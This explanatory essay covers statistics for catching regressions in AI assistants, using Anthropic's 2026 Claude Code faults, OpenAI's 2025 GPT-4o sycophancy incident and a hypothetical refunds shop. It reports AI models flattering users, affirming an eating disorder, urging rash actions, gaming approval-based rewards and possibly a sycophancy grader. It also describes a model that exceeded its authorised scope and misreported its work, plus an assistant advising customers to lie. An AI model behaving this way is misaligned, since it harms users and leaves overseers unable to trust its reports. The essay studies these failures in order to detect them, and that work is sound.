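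Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce these numbers. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains, versions tend to find the same tasks easy or hard. Comparing them task by task removes much of the variation that comes from the tasks themselves. With one trial per task and version, let f be the share of tasks where the two results differ and d the fall in the pass rate. The number of tasks needed is then roughly:

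n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − d²) / d²

Detecting a three-point fall takes about 860 tasks if the two sets of results differ on 10% of tasks, and about 1,700 if they differ on 20%. If the two sets are unrelated, they differ on about 34% of tasks, and comparing them task by task no longer reduces the number needed.

In favourable conditions the saving is large. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same model twice on 25,282 test questions, set to choose the most likely token every time, and only 1.3% of the results changed. With this method they could detect a drop of about 0.8 points in a model compressed to save computing. They also report detecting a drop of 0.3 points in a larger model on about 20,000 questions, but that evidence is borderline because only two of their three tests were significant at the 5% level. They count a drop if any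 one of the three is significant, which raises the risk of a false alarm.

Agents vary much more between runs. If an assistant passes a task 80% of the time, two trials of the same version will disagree 32% of the time, so a single pair of trials is weak evidence about that task. Running each task several times and comparing the averages reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the effect for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An ordinary comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to reach statistical significance. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

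Repeated trials measure the assistant's performance on these 300 tasks more precisely, but new tasks are still needed because repeats do not reduce the doubt about whether the tasks represent what customers ask. In Miller's formula, the benefit of repeats levels off once the randomness in the answers is small compared with the differences between tasks.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions whose result never changes when the model's answers vary a little. On one set of 12,032 questions, this removed over 40% of the questions but kept 86% to 89% of those on which a compressed model's result changed. However, like Ndzomga's filter, it would remove many of the shop's regression tasks.

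All these calculations may be optimistic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors usually reported for LLM evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If running more trials averaged out the noise those errors leave out, the shop would need roughly three to six times as many trials.

The same paper describes a more direct check. It compares a model with itself, which should show no difference, and then measures changes known to have an effect. The shop could run its current assistant through the suite twice, then run a copy with one sentence of the refund policy deleted. If the suite can't distinguish that copy from the original, a clean result for next week's prompt is weak evidence that nothing broke.

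### What the remedies cost

After the 2026 regressions, Anthropic promised to run a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. This most directly addresses the length limit. It also raises both the number of tasks and the number of changes tested in the earlier formula for running costs. If the shop ran 2,900 trials on each of its 20 monthly changes, it would pay $14,500 a month, over three times the cost of running all 300 tasks three times on each change. At the 5% level, it should also expect about one false alarm a month if none of the changes has any effect, or about ten if it checks ten separate scores per change. Someone would have to repeat the tests that raised a false alarm before the release could go ahead.

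In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), who work on coding agents at Google, recommend a cheaper routine. They write small tests for single actions, such as whether the agent asks a question when a request is vague. Because one run can be misleading, they advise against blocking a change on a single result and prefer to run tests in batches and watch the trend. The article gives no data on how many regressions this catches, and a bad change may already be in use by the time a trend appears. This routine would probably suit changes to tone better than changes to how the shop's assistant pays out money.

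Anthropic also plans to keep removing prompt lines one at a time to learn what each does. If the shop's system prompt had 40 lines, testing the 40 shortened versions with 2,900 trials each would cost about $29,000. This method can still miss lines that do harm only together, and Anthropic says the length limit hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes". Testing every pair of 40 lines would take 780 versions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) varied only three kinds of instruction, on format, persona and urgency, and needed 22,140 evaluations to cover 27 combinations on 164 problems with five models. A small team could instead remove everything it has added since the last good release, and test single lines only if the score recovers.

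Tests on live systems are the only remedy here that could have caught the misrouting, since they send requests along the same path as customers do. Their weakness is that a team can afford only a small number of trials each day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an outside tracker that runs the released Claude Code on 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks daily. A single day's result has to move by about 13.8 points to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points over a week (350 tasks) and 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 tasks). A real change exactly the size of the threshold would be detected only about half the time.

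The length limit was in use for four days, during which the tracker ran 200 tasks, so a test of this size would probably have missed a three-point drop. Running fifty trials a day would cost the shop about $4,600 a year and reveal large failures, including ones caused by its model provider.

Gradual rollout means giving a change to a few users first and waiting before extending it to everyone. Anthropic now promises this for any change that might make the model less capable. Its main benefit is that a bad change affects fewer people. Whether the team notices a fault depends on how well it compares users who have the change with those who don't, and Anthropic did not detect the 2025 faults in its small first groups. Waiting also delays good changes. If several rollouts overlap, users have different versions at the same time, which helped make the 2026 complaints confusing. The team should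 record which version handled each conversation.

Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code. This costs little, but fewer people will be trying out unreleased features. It would have done little to expose the caching bug, which stayed hidden in most command-line sessions even in the public version. Staff may also work differently from customers. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that by July the team was making 65% of its product code changes through Claude Tag, which works inside Slack. If most staff work goes through Slack, even the public version of the command-line program gets less everyday testing.

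The last remedy is better automated code review. When Anthropic reran its review tool on the faulty caching change, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is a single case, and the engineers already knew there was a bug to find. The company has not said how many false warnings the same settings would produce on bug-free changes.

### Whether the remedies worked

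The public evidence is limited. The measures promised in September 2025 did not prevent the regressions of spring 2026, but most of those measures concerned servers, and the 2026 faults were in Claude Code itself. The promise of more sensitive evaluations looks worse, because the evaluations of early 2026 again failed to reproduce the problems users reported.

One user has disputed that Anthropic fully removed the length limit. InfoQ says this user "independently confirmed" that the instructions were still in the prompt after 20 April, and treats the success of the user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the user quotes a request to be "short and concise", which differs from the word limits Anthropic published, so the prompt may have contained other instructions about brevity. The workaround's success is also one person's observation without a controlled comparison, so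 it can't show which line caused the trouble.

In July 2026 Anthropic made a much larger change, removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports "no measurable loss" on the company's coding evaluations. A shorter prompt has fewer lines to test and fewer combinations of lines that could cause harm. But Anthropic had also found no regression before it released the length limit. The strength of this evidence depends on how small a loss the evaluations could detect and whether they included cases such as long sessions with breaks.

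Code review has changed too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (October 2026) reports that Claude now writes about 90% of Claude Code, and that one change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. One reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code, which might help with bugs like the caching error, which came from how several existing parts worked together. The number of review rounds does not show how many faults still get through, and the team says it still lacks one of the controls it wants.

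## A failure known but not tested for: GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025

Running more trials doesn't help detect a fault that no task or grader measures. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the company's release tests specifically tracked it.

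*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, describes sycophancy as excessive agreement with the user's point of view, even when that view is false, unethical or harmful. It cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, which it supplied. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's main account of the incident, adds that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

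OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Anthropic needed weeks to confirm its server faults later that year. OpenAI was probably quicker because users could see this fault in ordinary replies.

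### How separate improvements added up

OpenAI's engineers usually test many small changes to training separately, then combine the promising ones into a single model and evaluate that. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

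The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small calculation shows how changes that look harmless separately could do this. Suppose a user asks about a hopeless business plan. All the figures are invented:

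| | Main reward | Reward for user approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If approval has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the frank answer's total score is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3w. The frank answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. Suppose w starts at zero and three separate changes each add 0.15 to it. The frank answer still scores higher after any one or two of the changes, so an engineer who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong. All three together raise w to 0.45, and training then favours the flattering answer.

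OpenAI has not published the weights it gave its reward signals, and it calls its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

There is good reason to suspect the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. This happens in ChatGPT, where a user who hopes their business plan is brilliant also rates the reply to it, while a stranger would have no stake in the answer. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings, and that the reward based on those predictions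 proved too easy to exploit.

### What each check found

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it to everyone:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Apparently passed, since these checks come before the A/B test |
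| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked with the model and judged how it felt to use | Some testers thought it seemed slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Users seemed to like it |

The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI explained that some of them were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, which may have been the same problem described differently.

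Even a dedicated sycophancy test might not have stopped the release. At the time, OpenAI used its tests of hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception more to track progress than to block launches, and it might well have treated a poor sycophancy score the same way.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few people's unease against good scores and satisfied users. It launched the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) considers that decision the biggest mistake of the episode. Lambert agrees that OpenAI should have listened to its testers, but he finds the decision easy to understand. He estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check, and he says that most of them looked strong and that researchers learn to trust what they can measure.

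Hindsight probably makes the testers look more reliable than they were. Lambert notes that models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down. OpenAI has not said how many testers objected this time, or how often testers object to versions that turn out to be fine. If they have doubts about half of all good versions, blocking a release whenever any tester has doubts would delay many harmless updates.

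But OpenAI could also have run a narrower test. It could have asked the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them, written 50 similar prompts, and had other people compare the old and new versions' replies without knowing which was which. That would probably have taken a few days. If an engineer at the refunds shop finds a new version too eager to please, she could do the same with ten tickets from customers who demand money the shop doesn't owe them.

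### Why approval ratings miss a fault that people enjoy

If people enjoy flattery, they will rate a model higher for being sycophantic. The previous section recommended running more trials when effects are small, but here a larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The A/B test also wasn't independent of the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, then used user ratings of this kind as one of the measures of the result. A team that tunes its prompts to its own test tasks has the same problem.

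Thumbs-up ratings can also miss delayed harm. A user can click seconds after reading a reply, but the harm from bad advice about a job or a marriage may take months to appear. By then the user may not connect it with the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

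It is less clear why users complained within days about a model that the A/B group seemed to like. Average approval can rise while a minority strongly dislikes a change. Users may also enjoy flattery at first but tire of it, and once people began posting the worst examples, others would have noticed the same thing in their own conversations. OpenAI's account doesn't establish which of these happened. Unlike thumbs ratings, written complaints let users explain what is wrong.

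Suppose a new version of the shop's assistant gives in when customers plead for refunds after the 14-day window, and in an A/B test 91% of customers rate it well, compared with 85% for the old version. The ratings are higher because the shop is paying refunds it doesn't owe. The team can still use the A/B test if it also counts how many refunds in each group break the policy.

OpenAI later did something like this in early A/B tests of GPT-5, measuring how often the assistant was sycophantic in a random sample of its replies. The conversations still came from real users, but OpenAI no longer relied on those users' approval to judge whether a reply was good.

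### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk, so although its account is right that "We can't predict every issue", that doesn't explain much about this failure. Its published Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its release process.

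Outside researchers had been measuring sycophancy for years. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews this work. In a 2023 paper, Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user seemed to prefer. Sharma and colleagues then checked whether five assistants matched users' views, gave way to their factual claims or copied their mistakes.

So sycophancy was an untested category, not an unanticipated one. Researchers had even written tasks for it already.

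One complication is that sycophancy takes several forms, and a test for one may miss another. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three kinds of test:

- **Giving way under pressure.** The model answers a question, and the user then disputes the answer with increasingly forceful objections, ending with a citation. The test counts how often the model drops a correct answer for a wrong one.
- **Echoing opinions.** The user expresses a view on politics, philosophy or language technology, and the test measures how often the model agrees.
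- **Social sycophancy.** The test looks for excessive validation of the way users want to see themselves.

The worst replies in April, which encouraged anger and rash decisions, seem closest to the third kind. The benchmark for it, ELEPHANT, is newer than the work by Perez and Sharma. If OpenAI had adopted only the older tests, the April model might have passed them. This weakens the case against OpenAI a little, but the company already had people studying emotional reliance and could easily have written a few prompts about quitting a job or confronting a relative.

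OpenAI's better argument is that the use of ChatGPT had changed. People had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice, which the company says it had not seen as much even a year earlier. OpenAI had not made that use a primary focus. The same kind of drift occurs when gift recipients start writing to the shop with no order number. This change helps explain why testing for sycophancy was a low priority, but OpenAI knew about the risk before the release and could have raised the priority.

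Lambert adds that memory makes ChatGPT behave differently for each person, so OpenAI would need to invent users with realistic histories to test it properly, and could never cover them all. He considers the sycophancy a simple error in training and evaluation. He rejects the suspicion, which he says is common among AI experts he knows, that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model and withdrew it only because of the reaction.

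The Model Spec could have helped OpenAI find the gap. The company says it had extensive tests for some of its principles, such as privacy and which instructions take priority, but was less confident about others. A team can list each written rule for its product beside the tasks that test it, and any rule without a task is untested. If the shop's refund policy and style guide had 40 rules between them (an assumed number), this would take about an afternoon. The team would still have to judge which gaps were dangerous and choose which tests to build first.

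### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to approve each model's behaviour explicitly before launch. It said that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a release, even when the evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' judgments and A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early.

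The new tests soon appeared. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages that resemble real conversations and could draw out a bad reply. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Sycophancy score |
| --- | --- |
| Latest GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In the early A/B tests, the fast version gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

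These results need some caution because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If a similar grader produced the published figures, the model may partly have learned to satisfy that grader. The sample of real conversations gives some protection against a model that has only learned to handle the test prompts, but not against a grader that overlooks subtle flattery. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises this worry and compares the model to a person who learns to flatter without getting caught. It gives no evidence that this happened and accepts that less blatant flattery is a large improvement in the short term.

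In October 2025 OpenAI also introduced tests for emotional reliance, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Emotional reliance was one of the subjects its researchers had been studying in April, but that research had not affected releases.

Evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch took longer to appear. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process" that, by September 2026, a model had to pass before staff could use it internally. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).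 Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations covering these behaviours.

This is good evidence that OpenAI will now cancel a planned release because of how a model behaves. A false account of the work is a kind of deception, and in April 2025 the company mostly used deception tests to track its progress. But GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were not sycophancy, and the reports don't connect the decision with the promises of May 2025. OpenAI might have made the same decision without those promises, since an agent that exceeds its authority can do direct damage.

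The decision was also easier than the one in April 2025, because this time the measured results were bad. OpenAI had promised to make a harder decision, to hold back a model that a few experts dislike even when it scores well and pleases users. None of these accounts describes a case where it has done that.

### Why one sycophancy score is not enough

A team that adds a sycophancy test still has to decide which conversations to include. In its 2026 study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic measured sycophancy separately for each topic on which people asked Claude for advice. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about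 spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Relationships made up 12% of the conversations about personal guidance. If the two sets of figures cover the same conversations, this topic contributed 3 of the 9 percentage points (12% × 25%), or a third of the sycophancy, and the rate across the other topics was about 7%.

The average could improve while the worst topics got worse. Suppose the next model's rate on relationships rose from 25% to 35%, which would add 1.2 points to the average. Health and careers together made up 53% of the conversations, so a fall of 2.5 points in their rates would subtract 1.3. The average would drop slightly, and a team that looked only at the average would report progress. Anthropic says it used the findings by topic when it trained two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

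The pattern extends beyond Claude. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested models from several companies and found more sycophancy in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work (p = 0.023). Sycophancy may also depend on how people reach a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares chat apps with API access, using the same prompts. A provider that tests only through its API could therefore misjudge how sycophantic its app is.

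That study also uses a test that the shop could copy. It pairs an account of a dispute from the person who was not at fault with a version told by the person who was. A model that sides with both must be wrong about one of them. The shop could write the same late return as a neutral question and as a message from a customer who insists they deserve a refund, then check that the assistant refuses both.

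Suppose the shop adds such demanding customers to 12 of its 300 tasks, and a new version gives in on six of them every time. The overall score falls by two points, well below the 5.5-point drop that 900 trials can reliably detect. If the shop reports those 12 tasks separately, their score falls from 100% to 50%. Running them 20 times each would cost $60 at the assumed 25 cents a trial.

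## What a clean test run says about failures nobody listed

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before April 2025, so they could have written a test for it. A team can't write a test for a failure nobody has imagined, so it can only work out how much reassurance its existing results provide.

### What testing can't show

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at tens of microseconds each, would take over 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users need every answer to be right. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only try a sample, and may miss whole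 classes of critical cases.

The remark has exceptions. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can try every input if there are only a few. Even when there are infinitely many, tests prove the absence of bugs for the inputs tested.

Neither exception helps the refunds shop. A 20-word message drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words could take 10⁶⁰ forms. Most would be nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test. The assistant's replies also vary, so it may pass the kettle task today and fail it tomorrow on the same message.

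So no number of passed trials can prove that the assistant will never invent a refund policy. Passed trials may still show that it rarely does, because Dijkstra's argument rules out certainty but not statistical evidence. His solution was to write programs so that people could reason about the code instead of treating it as a black box. The shop can do this with the code that pays out money, but not with the model, because nobody can read its billions of numerical weights as a set of rules.

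### The rule of three

Suppose the shop runs n trials and none fails. If the assistant's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate.

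*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons. Several published series of keyhole operations had reported no major injury to a blood vessel. These results were compatible with injury rates of up to 0.4% in the largest series and up to 12% in the smallest.

With 300 clean trials, the shop's bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day (an assumed figure, like the 25 cents per trial), the result is compatible with up to 1,000 failures a day:

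| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate | Cost of the trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | $75 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | $750 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | $7,500 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 | $75,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures could be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar problem in drug safety, where companies use the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects that appear only after a drug's launch. This can make those effects look more common than they are.

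The rule also works for one kind of failure at a time. If some of the 300 trials fail for other reasons but none contains an invented policy, the 1% bound still applies to invented policies. A failure that affects one conversation in 1,000 would happen about 100 times a day, yet it would have a 74% chance of not appearing in 300 trials.

### Why hand-picked tasks do not earn the bound

The calculation treats each trial as a random draw from real customer conversations, but the shop's engineers chose their 300 tasks, and every task from January begins with an order number. Suppose 5% of customers are gift recipients without an order number, and the assistant fails them all. It would then fail 5,000 times a day, five times the calculated maximum, and still pass the suite.

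The team has also tuned the assistant to these tasks. The 240 regression tasks are in the suite because the assistant already passes them, so the team learns little about other requests when it passes them again. Running each task three times doesn't lower the bound to 3/900, because three runs of the kettle customer's request still cover only one customer.

The assistant may also fail less often with real customers than in the suite if the team deliberately picked difficult cases. Without knowing how the tasks relate to production traffic, the team can't calculate an upper or lower bound on the failure rate in production.

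The shop could justify the 1% bound by drawing 300 conversations at random from last week's traffic and having people grade them. At five minutes each, grading would take 25 hours and cost $2,500 at the assumed rate of $100 an hour. If the graders found no failures and missed none, the bound would apply to last week's assistant and last week's customers. The hand-picked tasks would still be useful, because a random 300 might not include any attempt to collect the same refund twice.

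### Estimating how many failures are of a new kind

Most products fail sometimes, and a team can use the Good–Turing estimate to learn from the mix of failures it has seen. Good (1953) credited the formula to Alan Turing in *The population frequencies of species*.

Sampson, in *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation*, explains it with garden birds. Someone logs the first thousand birds they see, including 212 sparrows, 109 robins and one each of several uncommon species. Nightingales that visit occasionally might not appear in the log, but the next bird could still be one. The number of species seen exactly once gives an estimate of that chance:

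chance that the next item is of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen once / number of items examined

Suppose the shop's reviewers label 400 randomly chosen failures, and 12 of their failure categories contain only one failure each. The estimate is 12/400, so about 3% of future failures should belong to categories the reviewers haven't seen.

This works because a failure picked at random from the 400 can stand in for the last one to arrive. It would have been new to the reviewers only if no other failure shared its category, which is true of 12 of the 400. The algebra gives the same result. A category that accounts for a share pᵢ of failures has a probability of n × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ of appearing exactly once among n failures. Summing over all categories and dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, the average chance that a failure is new after n − 1 others.

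If 2% of the shop's conversations fail (another assumption), there are 2,000 failures a day, and about 60 would be of unseen kinds. The estimate doesn't show what those 60 are or how much damage they do.

The estimate is also imprecise with only 400 failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any mix of categories and, at 95% confidence, allows an error of about 26 percentage points here. That is a worst case, and the error is usually much smaller. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n, which means a typical error of less than 5 points for 400 failures. Even so, the shop should read "3%" as "probably under 10%".

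A bigger problem is that the estimate depends on how finely the reviewers divide the failures. It is zero if they label everything "bad reply", because no category appears only once, and 100% if they give every failure its own label. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) found a similar effect in wearable-sensor data and hospital records when they estimated the share of cases in categories with too few examples. In one set of movement data, the share rose when they split 14 activities into 78 combinations of activity, sensor angle and intensity. With still finer divisions, about 95% of cases fell in categories with fewer than five examples. The shop's reviewers should therefore agree on the level of detail before they count, such as labels specific enough to write a task from.

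A random sample of failures is also expensive to collect. If only 2% of conversations fail, reviewers have to read about 20,000 to find 400 failures, which would cost about $167,000 at five minutes each. The shop could label 400 complaints for far less, but the estimate would apply only to future complaints. It would miss most cases where customers receive money they aren't owed, because those customers seldom complain.

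### Software testing as species discovery

The sampling problem is easier in fuzzing, where a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software and watches for errors. Böhme treated each input as an animal and the path it takes through the software's code as its species. The Good–Turing estimate is then the number of paths taken exactly once, divided by the number of inputs tried.

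In one example, Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and only one input had taken each of 447 paths. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447/63.6 million, or 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was below 1 in a million. No input had crashed the program, so any path that led to a crash was still unseen, and the chance that the next input would cause a crash could be no higher than the chance that it would take a new path.

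A companion formula estimates the number of unseen species by squaring the number seen exactly once and dividing by twice the number seen exactly twice. If the shop's reviewers had found 12 categories with one failure each and 6 with two, the formula would give 12²/(2 × 6), or 12 unseen categories. This is a lower bound, since there may be many extremely rare categories.

Böhme tested the methods on six open-source programs, with ten 100-hour runs on each. For four of the programs, the estimated total number of paths came within 10% of its final value in the first 12 hours. The other two took 48 hours. The final values were also estimates, so this mainly shows that the estimates settled. On one of the two slower programs, new paths were still appearing in runs extended to 800 hours.

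Later work found errors in both directions. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and make variations of it, so their chance of finding a particular error rises as they run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, showed that the usual estimates substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who trusts those estimates might stop testing when the program needs a run many times longer. The shop's customers can also adapt. If one of them posts online that calling an item faulty gets a late refund, others will try it, and last month's counts will understate the problem.

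Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe the opposite error, which arises when researchers count pieces of code and one input reaches many of them. In their hypothetical example, the hundredth input enters a long branch of the program, and the number of pieces reached by only one input jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of 10.21. They instead count the inputs that reach at least one such piece, which gives 3/100. In tests on eight programs, this cut the median error to a fifth.

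The shop would have the same difficulty if reviewers recorded several failures from one conversation. Recording only the first failure, as hamel.dev advises for an initial review, avoids the difficulty but can hide a new kind of failure later in the conversation.

Even a perfect estimate covers only the inputs a fuzzer can generate and the errors its detector can catch. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) calls crash detectors "sound but not complete". A crash always indicates a fault, but many faults don't cause a crash, such as an image library showing every picture upside down.

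### When the product changes or the graders miss a failure

The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate assume that future conversations resemble the ones already examined. When the shop moves to a new model, its 400 labelled failures come from a product that no longer exists. The same applies, to a lesser degree, after a policy change or at the start of the Christmas season. Anthropic's caching error in March 2026 began with a single code change, so nobody could have predicted it from a count of February's failures.

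At 100,000 conversations a day, the shop collects 300 new ones in just over four minutes. If software can grade them, the team can quickly recalculate the bound after a release. But four minutes of traffic on a Monday morning may not represent the week, and an automatic grader may miss the new model's mistakes.

Missed failures are harder to deal with because they count as successes. Suppose the assistant advises 5% of customers to describe an unwanted item as faulty. If the graders check only the database and the stated refund policy, they may pass all of these conversations. The shop would then calculate an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate, even though the assistant was advising 5,000 customers a day to lie.

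Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

The shop can partly measure how well its graders catch mistakes by planting some. *Mutation Analysis* recommends this for ordinary software, where testers make small changes to a program and count how many the tests fail to detect. The shop could edit 100 good transcripts so that each contains a mistake. If the LLM judge catches 70, a clean run of 300 real conversations counts as only about 210, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.4%. That correction applies only to the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant.

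### Forecasting a rare failure from near misses

A clean run can hide useful information, because a request that produced a good reply once might produce a bad one in the next hundred attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model's reply to each test request shows a particular bad behaviour. They then predict failures in much larger deployments from how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

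Suppose the shop collects 1,000 real requests and samples 100 replies to each, looking for promises of refunds that break the policy. The first two rows of this table are invented measurements, and the last two are forecasts:

| Request | Chance of a bad reply | Logarithm (base 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst 1 in 100 | 1% | −2 |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 10% | −1 |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 32% | −0.5 |
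| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 56% | −0.25 |

The logarithm of the probability halves between the first two rows, and the method assumes that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in requests. The shop should therefore expect at least one customer a day whose request produces a bad promise more than half the time, even though most runs of the 1,000 requests with one reply each would be clean. The real method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities rather than just two.

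Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

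Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts. At 25 cents a trial, sampling the shop's 100,000 replies would cost $25,000, although the shop could save money by stopping early on requests that seem safe.

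The forecasts also depend on test requests and real ones coming from the same source, and the researchers tested them only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. Above all, somebody has to define a behaviour before anyone can measure its probability. The shop could forecast how often its assistant will promise a refund against the policy, but it couldn't have forecast the advice to lie, because nobody had thought to look for it.

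### Checks that do not name the failure

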